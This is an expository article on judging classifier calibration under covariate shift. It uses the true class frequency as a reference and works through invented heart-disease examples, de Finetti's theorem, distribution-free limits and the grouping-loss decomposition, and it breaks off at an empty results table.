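# True class frequencies as a reference for judging calibration under covariate shift

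## Calibration, covariate shift and the true class frequency

A probabilistic classifier takes a description of a case and returns a probability for each class the case might belong to. Spam filters work this way, and so do many weather forecasts and medical risk calculators. People who act on these probabilities need them to agree with what happens. For example, among the emails that a filter rates as 70% likely to be spam, roughly 70% should be spam. Statisticians call this agreement calibration, and they check it by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes.

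A calibration check applies to one population of cases, but classifiers are often used on another. Sometimes the two populations differ only in their mix of cases, which is called covariate shift. The true class frequency, which is how often each class occurs at a given input, then stays the same. If it is known, it can serve as a reference for judging predicted probabilities where the ordinary check fails.

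### Scores and calibration

Suppose a classifier uses a patient's age and blood pressure, x, to predict whether the patient will develop heart disease within the next ten years (class 1) or not (class 0). It outputs a score f(x) between 0 and 1 as its probability of class 1, so its probability of class 0 is 1 − f(x). A doctor who wants a yes or no compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5.

The classifier is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

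P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

Here X is the input of a randomly chosen patient and Y is that patient's class, also called the label. In words, among all patients who receive the score p, a share p belongs to class 1.

The idea of calibration comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were a little too low. Only a long run of 80% forecasts can show whether that number was right, because a single dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not prove the forecaster wrong.

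Calibrated scores are useful mainly because a simple rule turns them into decisions. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, it is best to act only on scores above 4/(4+1) = 0.8, and if this ratio changes, the user just calculates a new threshold. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that with miscalibrated scores, the user has to search the data for a good threshold and repeat the search whenever the ratio changes.

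### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

A classifier may give almost every patient a slightly different score, so there is rarely a crowd of patients with exactly the score 0.5 to count. The usual way out is to sort scores into ranges, or bins, and compare averages. Suppose that a hospital applies the heart disease classifier to 1,000 patients, waits ten years, and finds the following (the numbers are invented):

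| Score range | Patients | Mean score | Developed heart disease | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 500 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.50 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 200 | 0.80 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with the mean score on the horizontal axis, the observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point or bar for each bin. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Here the first point lies just above the diagonal and the other two lie clearly below it, so the classifier overstates the risk for patients it rates as medium or high risk.

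The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the picture down to one number. It is the average gap over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the patients:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07.

Chance alone produces some gap. With 200 patients in the top bin, the observed frequency of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.15 is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.02 in the bottom bin is little more than one standard error and may be due to chance. If the top bin held only 20 patients, its standard error would be about 0.11, and the same gap of 0.15 would be unremarkable. With enough data, the method roughly recovers the true calibration curve. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) illustrates this with 500 random samples from a known calibration curve, and the curve measured in ten bins has approximately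 the same shape.

The ECE also depends on the bins, and changing their number can give very different values for the same classifier. Bins can have equal width, as in the table, or hold equal numbers of cases; *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes both. Much work on image recognition uses another version of the measure, which bins the probability of the top-ranked class and compares it with the accuracy. On one toy set of 30 predictions over three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues get 0.187 when they bin the probability of class 1 and 0.212 when they bin that of the top-ranked class. ECE values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers compute the ECE in the same way.

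A classifier can also have a low ECE while giving no information about who is at risk. In the table, 310 of the 1,000 patients developed heart disease, so a classifier that ignored its input and gave every patient the score 0.31 would have an ECE of exactly zero on this population. For this reason, Silva Filho and colleagues advise using the ECE together with other measures of the quality of probabilities.

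### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates), p(x), differs between training and use, while P(y | x), the probability of each class at a given input, stays the same. Suppose the hospital is in a university town where most patients are young, and a practice in a seaside town with many pensioners adopts the classifier. The practice sees many more 60-year-olds, but we assume that a 60-year-old with a given blood pressure runs the same risk in both places.

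In label shift, the share of each class changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, as when an epidemic makes a lung infection more common without changing how infected lungs look on an X-ray. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, for instance because doctors redefine the disease.

The three are easier to tell apart by definition than in practice. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift subtle. In the seaside practice, more pensioners means more heart disease, so the share of class 1 rises even though only the inputs have changed. We therefore can't tell from a changed share of class 1 which kind of shift has taken place, and have to argue from how the data arise. According to Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*,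 covariate shift is typical of problems in which the inputs cause the label, as age and blood pressure contribute to heart disease, and label shift is typical where the label causes the inputs, as an infection causes shadows on an X-ray.

Covariate shift can be mild or severe. In a mild case, the seaside practice may see the same kinds of patients as the hospital, but in different proportions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when contrast and brightness are different. Many night images may resemble nothing in the training set. An input is out-of-distribution if it lies in a region with practically no training points. A 95-year-old patient would be out-of-distribution for the heart disease classifier if the hospital had never treated anyone over 70.

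### The true class frequency

The true class frequency at an input x, written ν(x) (the Greek letter nu), is the share of positive cases among an unlimited number of cases with exactly that input. For example, if x is age 60 and a systolic blood pressure of 150, ν(x) is the share of patients with exactly these values who develop heart disease within ten years. Unlike calibration, which concerns groups of patients who share a score, ν(x) is defined for a single input. It equals P(Y = 1 | X = x), which by definition does not change under covariate shift.

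Under label shift, the true class frequency ν(x) generally changes. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with the Bayes-optimal rule, which outputs the true class probabilities of the original population and is calibrated there. Even that rule needs a correction once the class shares change. ν(x) is a fixed reference because covariate shift is assumed, and that assumption has to be defended in each application.

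Other names for ν(x) in the literature include "true probability", "true posterior" and "long-run frequency distribution" (LRFD). Strictly, the LRFD is the set of frequencies for all the classes, which with two classes are ν(x) and 1 − ν(x). *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes, 2025) uses this name for the reference against which it compares six classifiers on synthetic data. Four are neural network methods, and two are from an older branch of Bayesian statistics that requires more computation. Because the researchers specified how the data were generated, they could compute the true frequency at every input and compare each classifier's score with it.

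Researchers used true class frequencies as a reference before the practice had a name. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) plotted a classifier's probabilities next to the true ones for an artificial data set. Silva Filho and colleagues built a two-class example from known normal distributions to draw a near-exact reliability diagram for each method they tried.

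### Where the calibration check breaks down

The result of the calibration check depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose that all 300 patients in the middle row of the table have the score 0.5. Half of them are under 50 with a true class frequency of 0.2, and half are older with a true class frequency of 0.6. The average is 0.4, which is what the hospital observed, and the gap is 0.10. At the seaside practice there are four older patients in this bin for every younger one, so the frequency in the bin is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 and the gap shrinks to 0.02. In a student clinic with the opposite proportions, the frequency is 0.28 and the gap grows to 0.22. The classifier and the true class frequency in each age group are the same in all three places. The score is always too high by 0.3 for the younger patients and too low by 0.1 for the older ones, but at the seaside practice these errors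 nearly cancel in the average.

Pampari and Ermon produced this effect experimentally. They drew training inputs and test inputs from two bell-shaped clouds of different shape, and made the frequency of class 1 depend only on the horizontal coordinate, in the same way for both. They trained a small neural network on the first cloud and then recalibrated it with isotonic regression, a standard method that uses labelled data to replace each score with an observed frequency, without ever mapping a higher score to a lower value. Of the points that then scored between 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80% belonged to class 1 on the first cloud, as good calibration requires, but nearly 100% did on the second. Recalibration could even make the scores on the second cloud worse.

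Labels from the second cloud would have made the repair simple. Pampari and Ermon note that such labels are often missing when the shift happens after training, and they propose using the old ones instead. Their method gives each labelled case the weight p_use(x)/p_train(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. With exact weights, which they could compute because they had made the data, this came close to what labels from the second cloud would have achieved. With real data, people have to estimate the weights from samples, and the estimates can get less reliable as the two populations become more different. For inputs that occur in the new population but not in the old one, the ratio is infinite or undefined. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls the problem "hopeless" if the ratio is unknown and may behave arbitrarily badly, because no method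 can then guarantee calibration without further assumptions.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with realistic shifts, including new hospital scanners and new geographic locations. Recent methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones, and methods that improved calibration on the shifted images often worsened it on the original kind. The team chose some training settings using data from the original distribution, because in practice the shifted test set is not available in advance. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a newer proposal, reports lower calibration errors on simulated covariate shift.

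All of these evaluations need labels from the shifted population, which the researchers had but users typically lack. The seaside practice can score its patients today, but it won't know for ten years which of them develop heart disease. Waiting may not help much for its patients aged 95, because the practice has too few of them to fill a bin and the hospital's records contain none.

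## What the true class frequency is and why real data do not reveal it

If a hospital could observe unlimited patients with the same age and blood pressure, it could find their true class frequency by counting. Real records contain few such patients, often only one.

### The limit of a share

To write the true class frequency as a limit, we number an endless supply of patients with the same age and blood pressure, and set yᵢ = 1 if patient i develops heart disease and yᵢ = 0 if not. Then, for a growing number of patients N,

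ν = lim (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N as N → ∞.

No finite record logically determines this limit. The share may be 0.40 after 1,000 patients, and the next million could still lower it to 0.30. To learn about ν from a record, we need an assumption that connects the patients we have seen with those we haven't. The usual one is that each patient falls ill independently and with the same probability. The share of 1s then converges to that probability by the law of large numbers. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probabilities as only degrees of belief, started from a weaker assumption.

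### De Finetti's theorem

A doctor regards a sequence of outcomes as exchangeable if her probability for it depends only on how many patients fall ill, not on their order. For her, "ill, ill, healthy" is as probable as "healthy, ill, ill". A doctor who expects prevention to improve from year to year would not regard the outcomes as exchangeable, because she thinks earlier patients are at higher risk than later ones.

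Exchangeable outcomes can still carry information about each other. Suppose the doctor thinks the frequency of illness in a rare group of patients is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Her probability that the first patient falls ill is 0.5, and her probability that the first two both fall ill is (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.34. If the first patient falls ill, her probability that the second will too therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

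De Finetti's representation theorem, which people usually cite from de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, shows that all exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of 0s and 1s have this structure. For any such beliefs there is a distribution p(ν) with

P(y₁, …, y_N) = ∫₀¹ ν^s (1 − ν)^(N − s) p(ν) dν,

where s is the number of 1s among the N outcomes. The term ν^s (1 − ν)^(N − s) is the probability of the sequence if every patient falls ill independently with probability ν. The integral averages this term over all values of ν, with p(ν) as the weight. (For the doctor with two candidate values, it becomes a sum of two terms.) Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes the result as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. The share of 1s also converges with probability 1, and p(ν) is the distribution of its limit.

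The sequence has to be infinite. If we draw both cards from a pile of one red and one black card, red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coin tosses fits them, because every such mixture gives some probability to two cards of the same colour.

The theorem allows a Bayesian to talk about an unknown frequency ν without believing that patients contain physical chances, as long as she judges that the order of the patients is irrelevant. Her p(ν) is then a prior, and after seeing s ill patients among N she replaces it with a posterior proportional to ν^s (1 − ν)^(N − s) p(ν). Two doctors with different priors will have similar posteriors after enough patients if neither has ruled out the values near the true frequency. The theorem does not determine which prior they should start from, and it can't establish that real patients are exchangeable.

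### From one frequency to a function

A classifier needs a frequency for every combination of age and blood pressure, so ν becomes a function ν(x). If we knew ν(x), it would be our probability that the next patient with input x falls ill. Since we don't, we average over the values that the training data D leave plausible, as Grefsrud and colleagues do:

P(y = 1 | x, D) = ∫₀¹ ν(x) p(ν(x) | D) dν(x) = E[ν(x) | D].

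The Bayesian predictive probability is therefore the posterior mean of the true class frequency. In the doctor's case, seeing one ill patient raises the probability that the true frequency is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the posterior mean is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, the same number as before.

The mean does not show how much the doctor knows. A colleague who is certain that ν = 0.5 also gives the first patient a probability of 0.5. But he gives a probability of 0.25 to the first two both falling ill, while she gives 0.34, and his probability for the second patient stays at 0.5 after he sees the first fall ill. Some classifiers report the spread of the posterior (the predictive uncertainty) next to the score to show this difference.

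A patient aged 61 is informative about patients aged 60 only if the prior connects the two ages. Grefsrud and colleagues note that scientists commonly assume ν(x) to be continuous and smooth, which provides such a connection. Without one, only patients with exactly the input x would be informative about ν(x).

### Is ν(x) the probability?

For a frequentist, ν(x) is the probability of class 1 at x and the score is an estimate of it, so a score of 0.5 where ν(x) = 0.8 is off by 0.3. For a Bayesian, the probability is a degree of belief about the next label, and ν(x) is an unknown quantity in the world. The doctor's 0.5 was a sensible probability before she had seen any patients, even if the frequency in the group is 0.8.

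A Bayesian who learns that ν(x) = 0.8, and knows nothing else about the next patient, assigns that patient a probability of 0.8, as a frequentist would. Both can therefore use ν(x) as a reference. When a prediction differs from ν(x), the frequentist sees an estimation error, while the Bayesian may see a prediction that correctly reflects how little information the data contained.

Grefsrud and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if its score equals ν(x) at every input. This is a stronger property than calibration in the usual sense.

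### It depends on the features

The input x contains only what the classifier receives about a patient. Suppose that half of the patients aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150 develop heart disease, so that ν(x) = 0.5. The hospital then adds a scan of the coronary arteries (again, the numbers are invented):

| Patients aged 60 with blood pressure 150 | Share of these patients | Frequency of heart disease |
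|---|---|---|
| Narrowed arteries | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Clear arteries | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All | 1 | 0.5 |

With the scan included in x, the true class frequency is 0.9 for half of these patients and 0.1 for the other half. Without the scan, a classifier that gives all of them 0.5 matches its true class frequency exactly, even though a doctor who has seen the scans would not give any of them 0.5. Both 0.5 and 0.9 can be correct for the same patient, because 0.5 is the frequency given x without the scan and 0.9 is the frequency given x with it.

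Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is unclear which group's frequency should be used as the person's probability. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for frequentists.

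Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a well-known puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Of the 10 Boy Scouts present, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. Did Alfred, the only Canadian Scout, sneak in? The frequency of not paying is 99% among all spectators, 10% among Scouts and 33% among Canadians, and there is nobody else in Alfred's own group to compare him with. (Taken literally, the counts clear him. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody who is both must have paid.)

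For a classifier, ν(x) refers to the group of cases that share every value on the list of features. The list defines this group but provides no data about it. Longer lists make the groups smaller, and a long enough list puts every patient in a group of one, like Alfred.

Whether a change of population is a covariate shift also depends on the choice of features. Suppose that 80% of the seaside practice's patients with this age and blood pressure have narrowed arteries, compared with 50% at the hospital. If x includes the scan, the change is a covariate shift, because the class frequencies are still 0.9 with narrowed arteries and 0.1 without, and only the mix of patients has changed. If x leaves out the scan, it is a concept shift, because the frequency at the same age and blood pressure rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

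### It depends on the process

The true class frequency depends on where the endless supply of patients comes from, because a database and the population it describes can have different frequencies. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients with the same input develop heart disease. All 300 return to the hospital and are recorded, but half of the 700 healthy patients move away or lose interest and do not return. The records then contain 300 ill patients among 650, a frequency of 0.46, while the frequency in the population is 0.30.

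More records of the same kind would still give 0.46. A classifier that learns this value has learned the true class frequency of the process that fills the database, but the doctor may care about a different frequency. If the hospital knows that it loses half of its healthy patients, it can count each remaining healthy patient twice and recover 300/(300 + 700) = 0.30. Grefsrud and colleagues describe a harder case, in which people want the frequency in an "unbiased" data set but do not know the bias.

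Some selective samples do not cause this problem. If the hospital loses half of its younger patients, and whether they fall ill does not affect who leaves, the frequency of illness at each age stays the same.

### One label for each input

Even with the features and the process fixed, real data usually contain no repeated inputs from which to estimate the true class frequency. If the hospital measured age to the minute and blood pressure to many decimals, no two patients would have the same input. Each input would have only one label, so the observed class frequency there would be either 0 or 1.

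Two imaginary worlds show how little such data reveal. In the first, ν(x) = 0.5 for every input. In the second, the class of each input was fixed in advance by a fair coin toss, so ν(x) is 1 at half of the inputs and 0 at the other half, without any pattern. As long as no input occurs twice, data from the two worlds have the same distribution, so no statistical test can tell them apart. Yet a score of 0.5 is perfect in the first world and off by 0.5 at every input in the second.

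The second world is absurd as a model of heart disease, because a patient's outcome could depend on the seventh decimal of her blood pressure. We reject it because of what we believe about heart disease; the data provide no evidence against it.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) derives the consequences for confidence intervals. Suppose a statistician wants an interval for each patient's ν(x), and requires that the interval for a randomly chosen new patient contain ν(x) with at least 90% probability. She wants this guarantee to be distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any distribution of inputs and labels. This requirement is fairly mild, because the intervals may fail for some kinds of patients as long as they succeed often enough on average.

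Barber proved that if no single input has positive probability, such an interval must also contain the patient's label, 0 or 1, with probability at least 90%. This is because ν(x) equals the label in the second world, so an interval that works there must contain the label with that probability. The data look the same in the first world, so the interval must contain the label just as often there.

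The intervals are therefore long. If ν(x) = 0.5 everywhere, Barber's formula gives an average length of at least 0.9, regardless of the number of patients. The statistician could achieve this length without any data by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. The bound is 0.75 if ν(x) = 0.2 everywhere and 0.05 if ν(x) = 0.01 everywhere, so short intervals are possible only where the label is almost predictable.

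### Repeated inputs and assumptions

Barber's result covers inputs that never repeat. Hospitals round their measurements, so inputs can repeat, and *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies how much repetition is enough. With 50 ages and 100 blood pressure values, there are 5,000 possible inputs. If we assume for simplicity that they are equally common, each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 patients has a 1/5,000 chance of matching, so we can expect about 100 matching pairs. If we add three features with ten levels each, there are 5 million possible inputs and the expected number of matching pairs falls to 0.1, so there are probably none.

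Matching pairs let us separate a classifier's error from the randomness of the labels. Take two patients with the same input x and labels y₁ and y₂. On average, the product (y₁ − f(x))(y₂ − f(x)) equals (ν(x) − f(x))², the squared distance between the score and the true class frequency. A single label isn't enough, because (y₁ − f(x))² is large even for a perfect score whenever the outcome is uncertain. Lee and Barber estimate the overall error of a fitted model from repeated inputs and build their intervals around the model's scores.

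They show that distribution-free intervals can become arbitrarily short if the number of inputs needed to cover most of the population, M, is small compared with n², where n is the number of patients. The shortest possible length then scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). If M is much larger than n², the intervals stay long. Intervals can be short even when M exceeds n and most possible inputs never occur in the data, but this also requires a good model to start from. Knowing exactly how common each input is does not reduce the shortest possible length, because the difficulty lies in the labels.

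Assumptions about ν(x) help much more. One can estimate ν(x) as the share of ill patients among those most similar to x. If ν(x) can't change faster than some fixed rate, the average error of this estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2 + d)) for n patients and d features. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many patients when d = 2 and 4,096 times as many when d = 10. Barber points out that such guarantees fail if the assumption is false.

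None of these results shows that classifiers are far from ν(x). A classifier may be very close to it at every input, but without assumptions nobody can prove this from data in which inputs rarely repeat.

### What the data can guarantee

Statisticians can give guarantees for groups. *Distribution-free binary classification* contains a bound for the frequency of class 1 in each of B bins. The bins must be fixed in advance or come from separate data. With probability at least 1 − α, the true frequency in every bin differs from the observed one by at most

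√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N,

where N is the number of cases in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. For a 90% guarantee over all three bins of the hospital's table, the margin for the top bin (200 patients, observed frequency 0.65) is 0.17. With 20,000 patients and the same frequency it would be about 0.01.

This narrow margin applies only to the average over the bin. Frequencies within a bin can differ widely, as they did between the younger and older patients in the middle bin.

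The same paper proves that some popular recalibration methods can't have a distribution-free guarantee of this sort, even with unlimited data. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, for example, fit a smooth curve that maps each score to a new one. Patients with different scores still have different scores afterwards, so there are no groups in which to count labels, and each score has only one label, just as each input did. Binning avoids this by giving many patients the same score. Binning also has a guarantee under covariate shift if the weights p_use(x)/p_train(x) are known exactly and lie between positive bounds L and U. The error bound then contains the factor (U/L)², which is 16 if the weights range from 0.5 to 2.

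Data can also expose a disagreement between two classifiers. Suppose one predicts an average probability of 0.3 for a large group of patients and the other predicts 0.6. Whatever the group's observed frequency, at least one classifier is off by 0.15 or more. Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure that finds such a group, corrects the classifier that fails on it, and repeats this until the two agree almost everywhere. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the procedure has to stop. In their example, 800 rounds and about 34,000 cases (leaving out constant factors) bring two reasonably good classifiers within 0.05 of each other on 95% of the population.

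Roth and Tolbert argue from this that having many cases eases the reference class problem, because the data can't keep supporting two very different models equally well. They also say that it does not solve the problem for a single person. In the earlier example, two classifiers that ignore the scan and give everyone 0.5 agree completely, but both miss the true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Asking several people

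We can observe a patient's ten-year outcome only once, but we can collect many labels for the same photograph by asking different people. CIFAR-10H, a data set from 2019, contains about 50 human judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs from ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships. If 30 of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat, the observed frequency of "cat" is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.07.

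These numbers estimate a true class frequency, but it is the frequency with which random people shown this photograph would give each answer. That can be very different from how often photographs like this one show cats. Suppose that 70% of the animals that look like this blurry one are cats. A sensible person who has to name one class says "cat", so if everybody is sensible, the frequency of the answer "cat" is 1.0. Conversely, a few careless participants can lower the frequency of the correct answer to 0.95 for a clear photograph. The answers also depend on who takes part and what instructions they receive.

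How much this matters depends on what the label should record. If the task is to predict whether readers find a comment offensive, we want to know the share of readers who say so. For an X-ray, the share of doctors who see a tumour measures their agreement, and a biopsy may show that the majority was wrong.

When the answers are the right target, even two per photograph form a matching pair, so the product from Lee and Barber's method can estimate how far a classifier is from the answer frequencies on average. To learn the frequency for one particular photograph, we still need many answers to that photograph.

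### Simulating the labels

Researchers can also keep real inputs and replace the labels. They take the hospital's ages and blood pressures, choose a function g(x) with values between 0 and 1, and give each patient label 1 with probability g(x). The true class frequency is then g(x), and they can compare any classifier's score with it for every patient. To keep the labels realistic, they can obtain g by fitting a model to the real outcomes.

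This tests whether a classifier can recover a known frequency from inputs with all the gaps and correlations of real records. It does not measure how close the classifier comes to the real frequency of heart disease, which may be much less regular than g. The choice of g can also favour one classifier over another. If g comes from a logistic regression, another logistic regression has an easy task, and a method that looks for sudden jumps gains no advantage because g has none. It is therefore better to repeat the test with several functions.

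The distribution of the inputs is still unknown in such a test. A researcher studying how a classifier behaves on rare kinds of patients has to estimate from the records how rare they are, and the estimate is worst where there are few records. Fully synthetic data avoid this problem because the researcher also chooses the distribution of the inputs.

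## Why matching the true frequency survives a change of inputs

If a classifier's score equals the true class frequency at every input, the classifier remains calibrated under any covariate shift. A classifier without this property can still be calibrated on the training population, but it will be miscalibrated on some other mix of the same inputs.

### The proof in both directions

Suppose that f(x) = ν(x) at every input, and take all patients in a new population who receive the score p. Each of them has the true class frequency p, so class 1 occurs among them with frequency p:

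P_use(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = E_use[ν(X) | f(X) = p] = E_use[f(X) | f(X) = p] = p.

The subscript "use" stands for the population in which people use the classifier. The first step relies on the covariate shift assumption, because it applies the ν of the training population to the new one. The mix of inputs does not matter, because any weighted average of copies of p is p. Pampari and Ermon make the same point about their two artificial clouds, noting that a classifier that had learned the true relationship would have been calibrated on both.

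The scores have to match the true frequencies at the inputs found in the new population. If the hospital never treated any 95-year-olds, scores that match at every input in its records may still be wrong for them.

For the converse, suppose the score f(x) differs from ν(x) for a positive share of the training population. Then it is too high for a positive share of patients or too low for a positive share. If it is too high, we form a new population by keeping only the patients with f(x) > ν(x). This is a covariate shift, because only the mix of inputs has changed, and every input in the new population also occurs in the old one. But every patient with score p in the new population has a true class frequency below p, so class 1 occurs too rarely at every score. If the score is too low instead, we keep the patients with f(x) < ν(x), and class 1 occurs too often.

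A smaller shift can also break calibration. Among patients who get the same score from a calibrated classifier, the scores that are too high balance those that are too low. If patients whose scores are too high become even slightly more common, and nothing else changes, the errors no longer balance.

By the same argument, the worst calibration error that a covariate shift inside the training support can cause is the largest distance between the score and the true class frequency (ignoring inputs with probability zero). If the score is always within 0.1 of ν(x), the frequency of class 1 among patients with score p is an average of numbers within 0.1 of p, so the gap is at most 0.1 in every population. If the score is more than 0.1 too high for some patients, a population of only these patients has a gap of more than 0.1 at every score.

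For milder shifts, the average of |f(x) − ν(x)| in the old population is enough to bound the calibration error in the new one. If no kind of patient becomes more than U times as common, the calibration error is at most U times that average. For example, if the average is 0.02 and no kind of patient becomes more than three times as common, the calibration error is at most 0.06.

### Two groups of patients

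Recall the coronary scan, with a true class frequency of 0.9 for narrowed arteries and 0.1 for clear ones. The share of patients with narrowed arteries is 50% at the hospital and 80% at the seaside practice. Suppose that three classifiers all receive the scan as part of x. The first ignores it and gives everybody 0.5, the second is too cautious, and the third gives the true class frequencies. If we treat each distinct score as a bin, their calibration errors are:

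| Classifier | Score, narrowed arteries | Score, clear arteries | ECE at the hospital | ECE at the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At the practice, class 1 has frequency 0.74, so the constant classifier is off by 0.24. The exact classifier is calibrated at the practice too, since in both places 90% of the patients with a score of 0.9 fall ill.

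Someone choosing between the constant and the cautious classifier by their ECE at the hospital would pick the constant one, even though its score is off by 0.4 for every patient, compared with 0.1 for the cautious one. When more than 62.5% of patients have narrowed arteries, the constant classifier also has the higher ECE.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and noise

The squared error between scores and labels includes the error that the constant classifier's ECE at the hospital misses. Let c be the frequency of class 1 among all patients who share a given patient's score. For the constant classifier, c is 0.5 at the hospital and 0.74 at the practice. We can write the difference between score and label as

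f − Y = (f − c) + (c − ν) + (ν − Y).

Squaring this gives three squares and three products, and the products are zero on average. At any fixed input, the labels average to ν, which removes the two products that contain ν − Y. Among patients with the same score, f − c is a constant and ν averages to c, which removes the product of f − c and c − ν. What remains is

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − ν)²] + E[ν(1 − ν)].

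The first term on the right is the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated classifier. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true class frequency among patients who share a score. The third is irreducible noise, which remains even if every score equals ν. Together, calibration loss and grouping loss equal E[(f − ν)²], the average squared distance from the true class frequency, so the scores match ν only if both are zero. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) takes this decomposition from earlier work by Kull and Flach. A similar decomposition holds for other measures of error, such as the log-loss.

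| Classifier and place | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Noise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, hospital | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Constant, practice | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Cautious, either place | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Exact, either place | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

For the constant classifier, the move to the practice turns about a third of the grouping loss into calibration loss. Their sum stays at 0.16 because the score is off by 0.4 in both groups. If the errors differed in size between the groups, the sum would also change with the mix of groups.

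The squared error (Brier score) ranks the three classifiers correctly, but with real data it doesn't show how close any of them is to ν, because the noise is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 may have nearly perfect probabilities for a noisy task or poor ones for an easy task. High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier is close to ν either. If half of the patients with a score of 0.7 have a true class frequency of 0.6 and the other half have 0.8, the classifier is calibrated for these patients and picks the more likely class for each, but every score is off by 0.1.

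Recalibration replaces each score with another, so patients who shared a score still share one afterwards. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this leaves the grouping loss unchanged or increases it. A hospital can therefore reduce the calibration loss to zero and still have a classifier that fails the next time its patient population changes.

### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on ν, which cannot be observed in real data, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the loss. They divide the patients who share a score into regions and compare how often class 1 occurs in each.

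If the observed frequencies among the 300 hospital patients with the score 0.5 equal the true ones, 0.2 in the younger half and 0.6 in the older half, then the variance between the halves is 0.04. The total variance of ν also includes the variance within each half. We can't observe that part, but it can't be negative, so the grouping loss in this bin is about 0.04 or more. If the older patients were a mixture of very different cases, the loss would be larger.

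The estimate needs two corrections. Observed frequencies differ between regions by chance, even if ν is the same everywhere. For n patients with overall frequency m, divided into regions with n_j patients and frequency m_j, the corrected estimate is

Σ (n_j/n)(m_j − m)² − [ Σ (n_j/n) · m_j(1 − m_j)/(n_j − 1) − m(1 − m)/(n − 1) ].

In the example, this correction lowers the estimate from 0.040 to 0.0395. With only 15 patients in each region and the same frequencies, the estimate would fall to 0.034. The other correction is for bins that contain a range of scores. Patients with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 probably have different true class frequencies, but that difference is not a grouping loss, because the classifier gives them different scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth calibration curve and subtract its variance within each bin.

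For neural networks, a decision tree finds the regions, using the network's internal representation of each input just before the final layer. The test data are split into two halves, and in each of 15 bins a tree is fitted to one half to find regions with different frequencies. The frequencies are then calculated on the other half, because chance differences in the first half would otherwise count as real. In a simulation with known ν, the bound came close to the true grouping loss when the regions were fine enough, while the estimate without the two corrections was much too high.

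The team applied the method to 15 image classifiers that had learned from ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.2 million images from 1,000 classes. The test images came from ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 of these classes. With so many classes there are few images of each, so the team only examined the probability that the top-ranked class is correct. Five of the networks show how much the results vary:

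| Network | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) | Same bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
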